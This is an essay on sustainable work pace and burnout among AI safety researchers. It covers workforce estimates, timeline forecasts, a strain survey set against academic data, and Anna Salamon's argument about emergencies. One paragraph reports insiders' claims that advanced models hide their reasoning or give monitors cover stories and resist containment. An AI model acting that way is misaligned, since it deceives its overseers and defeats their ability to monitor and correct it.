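# Proposals for sustainable urgency in AI safety work

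## Who the advice is for and why pace is disputed

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Many people in the field believe that the decisive years are close, and this belief affects ordinary decisions, such as how late to work, whether to begin a PhD, or whether to put off having children. They have long given each other advice about this. Julia Wise's post *Burnout and self-care*, listed on the EA Forum's *Burnout* page, dates from October 2015. The advice conflicts, mostly because the people who give it disagree about how much time is left and how well anyone knows what to do with that time.

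### The people

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the AI safety workforce had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. His figure for 2022 was 400. He used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites and, for the non-technical ones, guessed what share of the staff worked on safety. One reader, who works at a Cambridge research centre that McAleese had listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them should be counted. Another pointed out that many academics do safety work at institutions that never use the "AI safety" label, and expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting. The estimate is therefore closer to the staff of organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations than to everyone doing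 the work.

The technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how models work internally, or look for training methods that make them behave as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, was the largest technical group on McAleese's list, with 50 people. Policy staff work at places such as the European AI Office (50 people) and GovAI, an AI governance research centre (40). Campaigners work for groups such as Pause AI (20) and ControlAI (10).

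Safety staff at AI companies are in an unusual position because their employers build the systems that worry them. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The columnist Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Besides people with steady jobs, the field includes people who are on short grants or looking for one. A typical fellowship gives a newcomer a supervisor and one research project for a few months. GovAI's winter programme in Britain, for example, ran from January to April (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). Getting in is hard. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg mentions months of mostly unsuccessful applications before he turned to analysing the programmes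 themselves. Experience does not seem to make it much easier. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' work experience called moving into the field the most complicated career change they had made. A fellow with three months of funding and another application due has reasons to overwork that are unrelated to forecasts about AI.

Many of these people came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the movement's donors and alumni dominate the field. One funder with ties to the movement, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The article also describes a small social world, concentrated in London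 and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers often live with, date and befriend other researchers. The movement's aim and this social world both affect pace, because someone who has set out to do the most good possible can always think of one more useful thing to do this evening, and a housemate in the same field is unlikely to turn the conversation away from work.

### What they fear

The central fear is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual scenario, an AI system becomes more capable than the people in charge of it, pursues aims they did not intend, and cannot be stopped. Few think such a catastrophe is nearly certain. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, told reporters that he saw at least a 10% chance of AI-caused extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI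 researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over the same danger. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of attention that followed, as chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm within the industry and a struggle to turn it into action.

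By the end of that autumn, the worry was about models that already existed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources called these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some said that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson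 said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost. Because the sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't say how many employees "many" means, it is unclear from the story how common the view is. But the report helps explain why a person on one of those safety teams might feel that the emergency has started.

### AI timelines

Whether it has started depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some threshold. Forecasters choose different thresholds, so their dates are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, uses "transformative AI" for systems capable of dramatically changing civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the pace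 of technological progress. He picks this point because most plans need to produce results before it, and a plan that matures afterwards will probably meet heavy disruption.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have shifted, an observation Ord takes from the policy researcher Helen Toner. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30. Now a short timeline can mean under five years, and 10 or 20 years counts as long. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038.

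A single year is a poor summary of any of these views, because a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. For example, at the end of 2026 such a forecaster might give the following hypothetical probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 10% | 35% |
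| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
| 2037–2056 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecast peaks in 2028, the most likely single year for transformative AI to arrive. A planner who looks only at the peak might decide to live on savings and too little sleep for two years, although the forecaster thinks it 75% likely that those years will end without transformative AI. The median is the end of 2031, with half the probability on each side. A moderate-looking five-year plan based on the median doesn't account for the one-in-four chance of arrival before 2029. The median also doesn't show how late arrival could be, so the planner needs the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability and runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2056. A researcher who is 30 at the start of that interval would be about 60 at the end,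 and there is still a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside it.

Two people with the same forecast could still seem to disagree. One says that AI could transform the world within a couple of years, thinking of how much would be at stake. The other replies that it will probably take longer. Ord thinks much of the disagreement about timelines is of this kind.

In practice, people tend to set their pace by the shortest timelines in the range. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a takeoff within two years might see no time to stand around writing papers. The habit can extend to how people treat their own health. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026), an early-career applicant who had for years mistaken signs of depression for failures of discipline, wanted to warn others in the same position. makataomu put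 off the post for about six months "because timelines seemed short".

### What burnout means

The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, and lists three dimensions: exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO says the term should not be applied to other areas of life.

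Forum writers define burnout more loosely than WHO does. The EA Forum's definition covers any emotional, mental and physical exhaustion from overwork or stress in the context of effective altruism, and does not mention cynicism or lost effectiveness. Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, moves further from WHO by using the word for "people working hard at the expense of their long-term resources and capacities". This describes a way of working, which can go on for some time before any symptom appears. Someone who works fourteen-hour days, feels well and has dropped every friend outside the office is burning out in Salamon's sense but not in WHO's.

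*You're not burning out because you're tired* gives a different account of burnout. Its writer came into the office one day, tried to work and found that nothing happened. The writer attributes this to years of overriding deeper wishes and getting too little reward in return, and doubts the standard advice to meditate, take holidays and set boundaries.

The choice of definition affects the remedy. If burnout comes from stress that an employer has failed to manage, the employer should act. If it comes from overexertion, a person can decide to do less. If it comes from work that has stopped rewarding the person doing it, a two-week holiday will change little. WHO's definition, which covers only workplace stress, also leaves out people such as makataomu, who have no workplace in the field.

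Evidence of strain in the field is growing, though much of it is second-hand. In *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), the Korean journalist 이 (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of 22 September that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had gone on leave for mental health reasons. The institute is the largest technical group on McAleese's list, so even a few absences there would be noticeable.

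### The dispute over pace

Salamon calls it borrowing from the future when people skip sleep, meals, exercise or leisure, or run up debts, to get more done now. This depletes what she calls general-purpose capacities (health, skills, friendships, savings and curiosity), which help with many possible problems. People also lose slack, the spare time and attention that let them notice that something is wrong and change course. Borrowing can be sensible if the deadline is near, but if it is distant or unknown, the field may exhaust the people it will need later.

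Suppose two people start work at the beginning of 2027. One works 60 hours a week, breaks down after two years and leaves for good, while the other works 40 hours a week and can keep going for decades. By the end of 2029 they will have worked the same number of hours, because three years at 40 hours a week equal two years at 60. Under the invented forecast in the table, there is a 35% chance that transformative AI arrives before then, in which case the first worker will have put in more hours by the time it arrives. There is a 65% chance that it arrives later, in which case the second worker will have put in more. By the end of 2036, the second worker will have worked more than three times as many hours as the first.

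This calculation is crude, and either side can change the result by adjusting the assumptions. A defender of sprinting can argue that an hour's work matters more if AI comes early, when few people are working on the problem and governments are least prepared. If the early years are given enough weight, the 35% is enough to favour sprinting. Growth in the field also supports sprinting, since McAleese found that the number of technical staff was rising by about 21% a year, so replacements may be on the way. But newcomers need experienced people to train them, and steady workers keep gaining experience. The calculation also treats all hours as equal, though a tired researcher may spend many of them on the wrong project. Finally, it assumes that working 60 hours a week ends in collapse, which isn't true for everyone, though few people can tell in advance whether they could sustain it.

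The proposals in this debate address different parts of the question. Salamon offers two questions for deciding whether an emergency justifies sacrifice. Ord recommends planning for both early and late arrival of advanced AI, as a community if not individually. Some writers would save effort for "crunch time", a short, decisive period when AI does much of AI research and when safety work may matter most. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) asks people to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically unchanged. Elias Schmied argues for trying less hard. Others reject the idea that there is no time for rest, family and outside interests. Some urge leaders to stay calm while taking the danger seriously, and some demand that employers take on part of the responsibility through better management and support.

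The evidence for all this is mostly argument and testimony from essays, comment threads and first-person accounts, along with a 2026 survey of strain among people doing high-impact work. Readers can check an essay's reasoning, and one person's account of collapse shows that such collapses happen, but neither shows how common they are or whether the advice would have prevented them.

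## A 2026 survey of strain among people doing high-impact work

Many of the numbers in forum discussions of strain in AI safety in the summer of 2026 came from one small survey. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, ran it with his team. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in AI safety and similar fields. They recorded the conversation on 12 and 15 June 2026.

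### Who answered and what they reported

Clearer Thinking advertised the survey on the EA Forum as a study of the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. The notice listed existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety as examples. Clearer Thinking invited both people doing such work and people who had left it. Answers were anonymous. The survey took about five minutes without the optional sections and 10 to 15 minutes with them.

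Rodriguez says there were about 80 respondents. Greenberg says the number of answers per question ranged from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Respondents picked the challenges they had faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (a fear of not being good enough, or of having got the job by mistake) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer people chose loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties (28%), or fear of death, their own or others' (22%). Just over half (52%) thought these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered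 cutting back or leaving.

Yet very few respondents appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Rodriguez found this surprising, given how many had thought of leaving, and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of suffering, and that people can struggle a good deal without having either. He didn't give percentages for the disorders or name the questionnaires.

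One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout with procrastination, the cycle that critics of sprinting warn about. But Greenberg reported nothing about working hours, so his results can't show whether people who work 60 hours a week are worse off than people who work 40.

### What the design leaves open

People who struggle have more reason to answer a survey about struggling. Suppose the notice reached 1,000 people, 300 of whom had trouble switching off. If 45 of those 300 answered, and 21 of the other 700, then 68% of respondents would report the problem even though only 30% of the readers had it. This invented example assumes a strong skew, with troubled readers five times as likely to answer. The survey could also undercount the problem, because an exhausted person may not have the energy for another form, and someone who quit in despair may no longer read the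 forum.

The sample of 80 people is also small. Even if Greenberg's team had picked them at random, the margin of error on the 68% would be about ten percentage points either way. The figures for imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety are within six points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

Greenberg did not give separate results for AI safety, so his results combine people who test AI models for dangerous abilities with people who campaign against factory farming. His description of burnout was also looser than WHO's. It covered both lost motivation and feeling too stressed to function, so it might have included people who were bored with a project as well as people who couldn't get out of bed.

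The survey's question about how hard the work had been on people's mental health also had no option for "it made this better", as a couple of respondents complained. According to 80,000 Hours, some people said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. The relevant comparison for them is with worrying about AI while doing nothing about it, but the survey collected no data on people in that position.

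### The comparison with academia

A 59% burnout rate is hard to interpret without the rate in similar jobs for comparison. Julian Hazell cited the survey in a forum post calling for better mental health support, and Zsolt Kelly Bene, who does not work in AI safety, replied by questioning whether the field was unusual. He suspected that it had recreated a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace, with long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. He thought it was surely partly true that people in the field suffer because they are grappling with the end of the world, but he called this explanation "also flattering". He compared Greenberg's figures with numbers for early-career academics that a chatbot had found for him.

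| Challenge | Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% | PhD students who put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% or 39.3% | Symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Berlin doctoral researchers who were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
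| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% or 26.5% | Symptoms of depression |
| Thought of leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who considered leaving research over work-related mental health concerns |

Some of these figures match their sources. The 24% and 17% come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined studies of PhD students. Kelly Bene's footnote cites nine studies and 15,626 students, but those numbers apply only to the anxiety estimate. The depression estimate is based on 16 studies and 23,469 students. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 10% to 47% for depression and from 4% to 49% for anxiety.

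The 51% is also correct. It comes from a survey of more than 7,600 postdocs by the journal Nature, which warned that the respondents were self-selected. They answered in June and July 2020, when universities were freezing recruitment because of the pandemic. Nature's question was narrower than Greenberg's, which also included people who had only thought of cutting back.

The other two figures, 39.3% for anxiety and 26.5% for depression, are doubtful. Kelly Bene's table credits them to the same survey, but Nature's editorial on the results contains neither. It reports that 23% of postdocs had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and that another 26% wanted help but had not sought it. The 39.3% and 26.5% figures are best left out of the comparison until someone traces them to a source.

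A larger difficulty is that the columns measure different things. Most of the studies that Satinsky and colleagues combined used screening questionnaires, which ask about symptoms over the past week or two and count anyone who scores above a set threshold as a likely case. These questionnaires classify about twice as many people as depressed as clinical interviews would. Ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list of challenges is a much looser criterion. The closest thing to a screening result in Greenberg's findings is his remark that very few respondents seemed to have a disorder. If his team used a similar questionnaire, his respondents were doing better than PhD students, about a quarter of whom screen positive for depression.

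Surveys that let academics name their own problems make a fairer comparison. In CAPS's *All is not well with Canada’s postdoctoral scholars*, based on a 2020 survey, 79% of postdocs reported mental health challenges. The most common were feeling overwhelmed by tasks (49%), loneliness (38%), and anxiety or panic attacks (35%). It is unclear whether those percentages refer to all the postdocs or only to the 79%. If they refer only to the 79%, about 30% of all the postdocs were lonely, close to Greenberg's 32%. For imposter syndrome, the review *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students* cites a Ghent University sample in which 50.6% of PhD students believed they had it, and a study of 130 Romanian psychology graduate students in which 56% scored high or very high. Both figures are closer to Greenberg's 60% than the table's 42% is.

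The survey gives little reason to think that people in high-impact work are much worse off than young academics. But distress is common in academia, and two groups can be equally distressed for different reasons.

### Short contracts and insecure posts

Research on academics supports part of Kelly Bene's explanation. *Early- and Mid-Career Researchers*, an Australian survey, found that symptoms of depression and anxiety were about as common as in the general population, but more common among junior staff, people working overtime and people with insecure jobs. Vox's *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety* covers a Dutch Young Academy report linking such symptoms to temporary contracts, publication pressure and a lack of social safety. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* reports that depression and anxiety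 among British PhD researchers rose with weekly hours, loneliness and imposter thoughts. These findings are all correlations, and unhappiness may also lead people to work more slowly, stay later and find it harder to win a permanent post.

A much larger recent review, *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), combined the existing studies and supports the same conclusion. Possible causes include short-term contracts, fierce competition, isolation and abuse of power by senior staff, according to *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia* in Optics & Photonics News. Samples from the United States had much lower rates than samples from elsewhere, so the right benchmark for an AI safety researcher in San Francisco may be wrong for one in London. This complicates any comparison with Greenberg's results, because he did not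 say where his respondents lived.

Another forum user objected that academics have poor mental health because of bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded and free of those pressures. If both groups are equally distressed, something else must be distressing AI safety workers, and dread of catastrophe is the obvious candidate. This inference is reasonable if AI safety jobs are secure, but Kelly Bene collected evidence that many are not.

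He began with fellowships, whose organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, plus about 300 others. Many of these places last only 9 to 12 weeks, so the yearly total can't be compared directly with McAleese's estimate of 1,100 full-time staff. But if 2,250 fellows each worked full time for 12 weeks, about 520 would be working at any one time, nearly half McAleese's estimate for the whole field. This is only a rough guide, because some fellowships are part-time and others run for up to five months.

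MATS, a competitive research fellowship, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4–7%. Of its past fellows, 63% had applied for independent research funding as soon as the programme ended. About three quarters now continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which in 2024 required them to win an outside grant. Five months after one such extension, MATS found that of 18 people it tracked, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety, which Kelly Bene takes to mean that many are moving from one temporary post to the next.

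They may be, although the retention figure would look the same if most of them had found steady jobs. In a dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, only 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, which weakens the picture somewhat. Nobody has published a count of how many AI safety workers have permanent contracts, and Greenberg's results don't include employment status. The evidence shows that insecure work is common among people entering the field, but not that it caused the strain in the survey.

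### Whether dread adds something

People who support AI safety workers professionally tend to think the subject itself does harm. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, written by a psychotherapist, describes patterns "highly specific to this group" and attributes them to the unusual nature of the field. *Knowing too much alone*, written by a coach, compares the distress to pre-traumatic stress, which is distress about something that has not happened yet. Researchers first studied it in soldiers awaiting deployment, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists, who grew more distressed as evidence accumulated and had few people around them able to talk about it. Similarly, the coach's clients say that when they try to describe their worries to friends, they end up either giving a twenty-minute lecture on AI or hearing that somebody surely has it under control.

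The coach admits to a professional interest in people taking the problem seriously and knows of no study that tests the idea in AI safety. Therapists and coaches also meet mainly people who have sought help, so they can describe a kind of distress in detail without knowing how common it is.

*What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum post from August 2026, describes burnout in more ordinary working conditions. Its writer saw a fair amount of it during a summer residency at Constellation, an office shared by staff of many AI safety organisations. A senior programme manager suggested to the writer that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to disengage. One resident arrived well connected and ready for a major life change, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload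 alone didn't seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, colleagues discussed AI over lunch, and housemates also worked on it.

Dread only loosely explains that case. The strain could equally come from living and working with the same people, which would wear someone down in many other fields. The writer also describes vague expectations and poor follow-through by senior colleagues, problems that can arise without any threat of catastrophe.

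Greenberg's own results slightly favor ordinary causes. Fear of death and hopelessness, the items most directly connected with catastrophe, were among the least chosen, while difficulty switching off and imposter syndrome, which are common in academia, were chosen most often. Guilt is harder to attribute. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough", since there is always more suffering to relieve. A belief in near-term extinction would strengthen that feeling, but someone who distributes malaria nets could have it too. Part of what people call dread may be a sense of unlimited duty, which is also found in other causes and which many AI safety workers brought with them from effective altruism.

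### Another survey, and the missing data

A smaller survey from 2024, *2/3 Aussie & NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*, did focus on AI safety. It covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 who worked in the field and 20 who hoped to. Its purpose was to find out what held back their careers. The biggest barriers, rated for intensity out of 5, were a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11) and a lack of mentorship (3.03). Of the 36 people who answered the questions about feelings, 30 experienced negative emotions at least sometimes.

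The two thirds in the title are the people who felt lonely "sometimes" or "often". Another two people "always" did. Counting only "often" and "always" lowers the share to 14 out of 36, or 39%, which isn't far from the 32% who chose loneliness in Greenberg's survey. Because changing the threshold nearly halves the result, headline percentages from different surveys are a poor guide to who is suffering more. More than half of this group had no AI safety job, so their loneliness may have as much to do with being outside the field as with their beliefs about AI.

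Greenberg's team could start by splitting the existing answers by cause area, but the groups would be tiny. If 27 of the respondents worked on AI safety, a percentage for them could be off by nearly twenty percentage points in either direction. A better study would give the same validated questionnaires to AI safety workers and to other machine learning researchers of similar age, in the same countries and on similar contracts. It would also ask about working hours, contract end dates, the quality of supervision, how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, and how soon they think it could happen.

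If job conditions explain most of the strain, AI safety workers with permanent posts and decent managers should be about as strained as people with similar jobs in other fields. If dread about AI also contributes, people who expect catastrophe soon should be more distressed than colleagues with the same contract and hours. Even that result would be ambiguous, because low mood can make a catastrophe seem more likely. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see whether distress falls when someone on a fellowship gets a permanent job, or jumps among securely employed staff after alarming news about AI.

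*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a planned interview project that could supply a small part of this. Interviewers would ask AI safety workers how the work has affected their relationships and, where possible, also talk to their parents, partners, old friends and former colleagues. Those people remember the worker from before, and can say whether the trouble switching off began with AI safety or was already there at university.

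## Anna Salamon's two questions about emergencies

Many people who get worn down in AI safety work explain their sacrifices by saying that AI is an emergency. Anna Salamon had heard this from various people before she published *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* in July 2022 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. She had worked on AI risk since 2008, and for much of the 2010s she had helped run the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops.

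Salamon thought people were somewhat justified in calling AI an emergency, but she wanted to know what sort of emergency they meant. She asked how long it would last and how well anyone knew what would fix it. She introduced the essay as a mixture of straightforward reasoning and personal opinions that are hard to justify.

### Deadlines and maps

Whether someone should borrow from the future, in Salamon's phrase, depends on how soon the harm arrives. Staying up all night may help someone who has five hours to deal with a problem, but someone with a year should go to bed, because they would lose more to tiredness over the following days than they gained that night. Other resources run down at different rates, so a person might neglect exercise for a month with little harm, but not for three years. People should therefore live more normally the longer an emergency lasts.

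In the comments, Noosphere89 argued that human stress reactions are poorly suited to this emergency, because they evolved for emergencies lasting a few days at most and this one could last years. Kaj Sotala doubted the premise, since famines and feuds within a tribe could go on much longer. Valentine replied that instincts can still serve people who are far from a goal, as long as they understand the distance. People who want to visit a friend on the other side of the country, for example, don't set off on foot but walk to a computer and buy a plane ticket. He thought that someone panicking about something years away had not properly taken in the situation.

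Salamon's other question is about knowledge, or what she calls having an accurate map. Her example of a good map is a family that knows it will certainly lose its home unless it makes the mortgage payments. A parent may then be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because the parent knows exactly what the sacrifice will achieve. Without such a map, Salamon would mostly keep her general-purpose capacities, even if the problem is very important and the deadline is close.

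Suppose ten research directions look equally promising and only one will turn out to matter. Someone who gives up sleep and friends to do 50% more work on one of them has a 90% chance of gaining nothing by it. If they stay healthy and keep learning instead, they can switch when the right direction becomes clear, provided that happens in time. But friendships and wide reading take a while to help, so if the deadline is six months away, neither approach may achieve much. When people don't know which work will matter, the case for building general-purpose capacities therefore still depends partly on how much time is left.

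Two comments challenge other parts of the argument. Salamon had written that much of what people do when nothing is urgent, such as reading, learning crafts and making friends, leaves them more capable. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thought much of daily life, such as texting and watching YouTube, just makes people happy for the moment and raises their standing with friends. If he is right, a researcher who gives up an evening of videos to work may lose very little. TekhneMakre thought that people who don't know what to do should get better at philosophy, because it can reveal new ways to influence the outcome. TekhneMakre's comparison was a programmer who has the wrong theory of a program and keeps adding special rules, such as 5 + 8 = 13. On this view, people who understand the problem poorly have a reason to work on understanding it, which is itself a kind of AI safety work and could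 take up as many evenings as any other kind.

Salamon then applied both questions to AI. She would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or was more than thirty years away. She was more confident that the maps were inaccurate. For all she knew, most of the people burning themselves out on a particular plan would contribute at least as much, even over five years, by building general capacities instead.

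She said that her conclusion depended more on the poor maps than on the dates, and an exchange in the comments supports this. A reader called Shmi asked whether people who drop everything to work on AI safety hear how uncertain the dates are. Salamon answered that even if AI came in about five years, giving up hobbies and deep interests would probably still not help in most cases. Shmi then compared AI safety to a marathon of unknown length, and thought sprinting would make sense if people had five years to do ten years' worth of clearly defined work. Salamon's answer suggests that a new forecast alone would not have changed her advice much unless it put AI very close, though better knowledge of what to do might have.

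Salamon's list of things the community should build up before advanced AI arrives includes trust in one another's word, integrity under pressure, scientific and engineering skill, the ability to love and form deep friendships, and practice at finishing projects, such as films, books or experimental cities. It also includes time, meaning slower progress in AI and chip manufacture. Machine learning skills come last, and she warns that they are in some tension with wanting more time, presumably because people can use them to speed up AI.

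Salamon wanted people working on AI to do the obvious experiments where they could do so without wearing themselves out, and she liked to see people push their limits on work that excited them. She saw no sense in burning out on, for example, a random machine learning internship. Two people in the same building can answer her questions differently. An evaluator with a week to test a model before its release has a short deadline and a fairly clear task, so a few late nights may be worth it, while an intern who hopes that a project will somehow help has no such deadline or task.

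### Wake-up calls and contagious alarm

An emergency can also improve how someone lives. A friend who had cancer told Salamon that coming close to death can put people in touch with what matters to them, and she had read similar accounts by strangers. She suspected, without much confidence, that some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope it will clear away stale habits and obligations in the same way. If it does, they might find courage, face small conflicts, see friends now instead of later, or try research that could surprise them.

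Salamon thought an observer could distinguish a wake-up call from borrowing by its effect on a person's long-term capacities. People who have had a wake-up call look after their homes, exercise, study and seem unusually willing to question comfortable excuses. People who are borrowing rely on stimulants, live in unpleasant homes and say they have no time for exercise or textbooks. Both may say they have finally become serious about AI. The signs take a while to show, so someone in the first excited weeks of a new cause could easily mistake one for the other.

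In a section she cut from the essay and posted as a comment, Salamon asked why so many things seem urgent. When she looked at Twitter or asked her Lyft drivers what was going on, she kept hearing that there was an emergency, usually about something other than AI. She suspected that such messages spread partly because of their form. Like a chain letter, a message gets passed on more if it tells people to give up some leisure and risk annoying their friends to spread it. It also hurries people, which makes them worse at noticing bad arguments, and con artists rush their victims for the same reason.

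If false alarms spread almost as well as true ones, hearing an alarm is only weak evidence that it is true. As a made-up example, suppose one in ten possible emergencies is real, and real ones produce a loud public alarm 90% of the time. If false ones do so 60% of the time, an alarm raises the chance that the emergency is real from 10% to only 14%. If false ones did so just 10% of the time, an alarm would raise the chance to 50%.

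Salamon said that none of this makes any particular alarm false. To judge whether one is, people have to look at the evidence about AI itself. She advised treating a claim that X is an emergency requiring action Y roughly as most people already treat a request for money, and asking whether the claim reached them through calm reflection or through frightened people who had not thought it over. She also pointed out that "X is in a bad way" is more likely to be true than "X is in a bad way, and you should wear yourself out doing Y about it", since more things must be true for the longer claim to hold.

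Salamon called this section lower in quality than the rest and was unsure how relevant it was. An obvious weakness is that reassuring messages also spread more easily, because people like to hear that they may rest, and they share essays with that message.

### Shlegeris's case for a risky sprint

Salamon had written that she saw burnout more often than was optimal for reducing AI risk. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that runs machine learning experiments for AI safety, asked how much burnout would be optimal. He stressed that he was very unsure, but thought it might be a lot. He believed a reasonable number of people are good enough to hire if they can work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. For such a person, trying 60 hours might have the highest expected value, even at the risk of burning out and leaving the field for good. This would be especially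 likely if labour now is worth much more than labour later, for example because many more people will want to do the work in a few years.

Salamon thanked him for saying something that might be unpopular, and described a world in which she would agree with him. In that world, only one engineering project could affect AI safety, and each person would matter to it for only a year or two, either because AI was two years away or because a crowd of newcomers was about to arrive. She thought people who worked obsessively for 60 hours a week would probably get more done there than if they worked 35, and might also feel saner, because people who hold themselves to 35 hours in a crisis may have to stop feeling how much the work matters. She would still want them to take holidays or a weekly day of rest, so that they didn't work hard on pointless subtasks.

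But she didn't think 2022 was like that. AI was probably more than five years away. The field was gaining people, but not at a crazy rate. A young engineer who kept paying attention and learning could hope to be more productive in two years, which might roughly offset the effect of the newcomers. Redwood would also want veterans who knew its methods.

Salamon had made the mistake herself. In 2009 she decided she needed to work hard for only about five years, maybe ten, because she expected to be a negligible part of the effort after that, so it seemed fine to cut corners. Thirteen years later, she thought she was still a non-negligible part of it.

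She also questioned how much it matters whether a person clears the hiring bar. No single project made up most of AI safety, and many projects were short of managers. A person who just clears the bar adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate, or between one more worker and a less busy manager. A person who misses it can still do something useful elsewhere.

Her last practical reason was that the field was still confused and needed people who would notice small mismatches between what they were doing and what made sense, and who would change course even if it was embarrassing. She expected more of this from people averaging 35 hours a week than from people averaging 60, apart from short sprints and experiments. Long stretches at 60 hours often mean quietly giving up on important personal goals, and she thought people who do that find it hard to care sincerely about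 anything. She conceded that being willing to do dull work on other people's projects is valuable and that many people lack this willingness.

Salamon's reply also discusses what happens to a group that reasons in Shlegeris's way. Firefighters deciding whom to rescue can rank people's usefulness and stay clear-headed, because they know what their actions will do. In a field where people lack that knowledge, Salamon thought, such rankings make them afraid, competitive about status and less honest about their doubts. Some already claimed to believe in an organisation's plan because they wanted a job there. After a gathering of leading effective altruists, a friend of hers joked that everyone had asked each other which of 30 organisations they worked for, each with at most a 0.1% chance of saving the world. Even if those chances simply added up, they would come to 3%, and the friend complained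 that hardly anyone discussed the remaining 97%.

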